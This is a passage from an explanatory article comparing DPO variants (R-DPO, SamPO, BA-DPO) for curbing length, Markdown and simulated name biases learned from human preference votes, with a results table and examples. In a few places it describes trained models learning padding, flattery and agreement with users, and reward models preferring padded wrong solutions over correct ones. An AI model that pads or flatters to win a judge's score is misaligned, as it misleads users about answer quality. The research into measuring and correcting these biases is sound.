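In MultiPref, an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other won 73% of the time. As with R-DPO's alpha, we can't tell from the votes alone how much of that preference is bias. Subtracting a constant $c$ from theta and adding it to the model's reward for the feature leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but it multiplies the model's odds of using the feature by $\exp(c/\beta)$, or about 2.7 when $c$ and beta are both 0.1. The researchers start training from the reference model with theta at zero, which is meant to keep the feature about as common as before.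 Developers can also set a target rate for the feature, but they have to choose that rate themselves.

### BA-DPO beside the length-only methods

The researchers ran each training method three times on MultiPref. They measured length and how much better the implicit reward predicted annotators' votes on pairs with clearly unequal lengths than on other pairs. A positive difference suggests that the model has learned the annotators' preference for long answers, and a negative one suggests that it leans towards short answers.

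| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, alpha 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one theta | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the growth in length, while R-DPO removed 77% to 89%. The researchers argue that R-DPO went too far because its gap is negative. That is reasonable, but the main comparison tested R-DPO at only one alpha, and a smaller alpha might have given much the same result as BA-DPO. The practical advantage of BA-DPO is that it sets the strength of the correction automatically.

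Separate runs used BA-DPO to correct for Markdown instead of length, and none corrected for both. BA-DPO closed the Markdown gap on the 0.5B model and halved it on the 8B model, though ordinary DPO had barely increased Markdown use.

BA-DPO corrected two biases together in an artificial dataset, where each answer could end with a name and simulated annotators favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. On the 0.5B model, DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO kept it at 0.55. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated votes followed the formula it assumes.

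When BA-DPO's list of features included only gender, it removed 28% of the gender shift instead of 89%, and the racial bias stayed as strong as under DPO. So an incomplete list gives BA-DPO the same weakness as a length-only method.

### A long answer and a padded one

Length and verbosity are different. Suppose someone asks how to replace a bicycle's inner tube. A 300-token answer that gives every step contains no filler, while a 120-token answer leaves out checking the tyre for the thorn that caused the puncture. If someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, a 45-token answer that praises the question, gives the year and offers further help is almost entirely filler, because "1989" answers the question in about 5 tokens.

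If annotators picked the longer answer both times, a good remedy would keep the preference in the inner-tube pair and weaken the one in the Berlin Wall pair. R-DPO weakens the inner-tube preference more because it applies a fixed penalty per token. With alpha at 0.01, the inner-tube pair starts with a weight of 0.14 and the Berlin Wall pair with 0.40. Olmo 3's 100-token filter would drop the useful inner-tube pair and keep the padded Berlin Wall pair. SamPO starts both pairs at 0.5 and has no term for filler. BA-DPO also treats the pairs alike if the feature is length. A limit of 50 words, as in LIFT-DPO, would allow the padded answer.

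Choosing the shortest of the near-best answers can separate the two cases. It picks "1989" if the judge scores both answers about equally, and it keeps the full repair instructions if the incomplete ones score clearly lower. This works only if the judge doesn't reward filler. BA-DPO could also separate the cases by using a feature such as opening compliments, if someone writes a reliable detector for it.

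A judge that confuses length with verbosity can prefer wrong answers. Fein and colleagues had a model pad correct solutions to grade-school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They tested several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. These models chose an incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded. An older reward model had the opposite bias. A padded correct solution should score lower than a concise one but higher than a wrong one.

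### The case for correcting only length

The best argument for correcting only length is that length is easy to measure. Correcting many biases means naming each one, finding a way to detect it and deciding how much of the preference for it is legitimate. Markdown is easy to detect, but detecting flattery or unjustified confidence usually requires another model, which makes its own errors. Fein and colleagues found that their simple correction worked for length, hedging and answer position but not for agreement with the user.

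Length also seems to be the bias that DPO amplifies most. MultiPref's annotators favoured much longer answers and answers with Markdown by similar odds, roughly 2.7 to 1, but DPO added 96 tokens to the 0.5B model's answers and barely changed its use of Markdown. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that correcting several biases doesn't fully answer the objection, because uncorrected features can still change.

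The evidence favours a mild length correction over trying to correct every bias at once. The clearest harm came from penalties that pushed answers well below their starting length. With a moderate penalty, nobody has shown a clear shift to another feature in DPO. BA-DPO is worth considering if a team knows that another detectable bias is growing.

But the objection is strong enough that a team should measure more than length and overall win rate. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking confidence, agreement with the user and correctness in the trained model's own answers. The losses in mathematics under R-DPO are another reason to test correctness separately. The choice of test matters too, because in the GRPO experiment a team that looked only at answer length and MMLU would have considered the strongest penalty a success.
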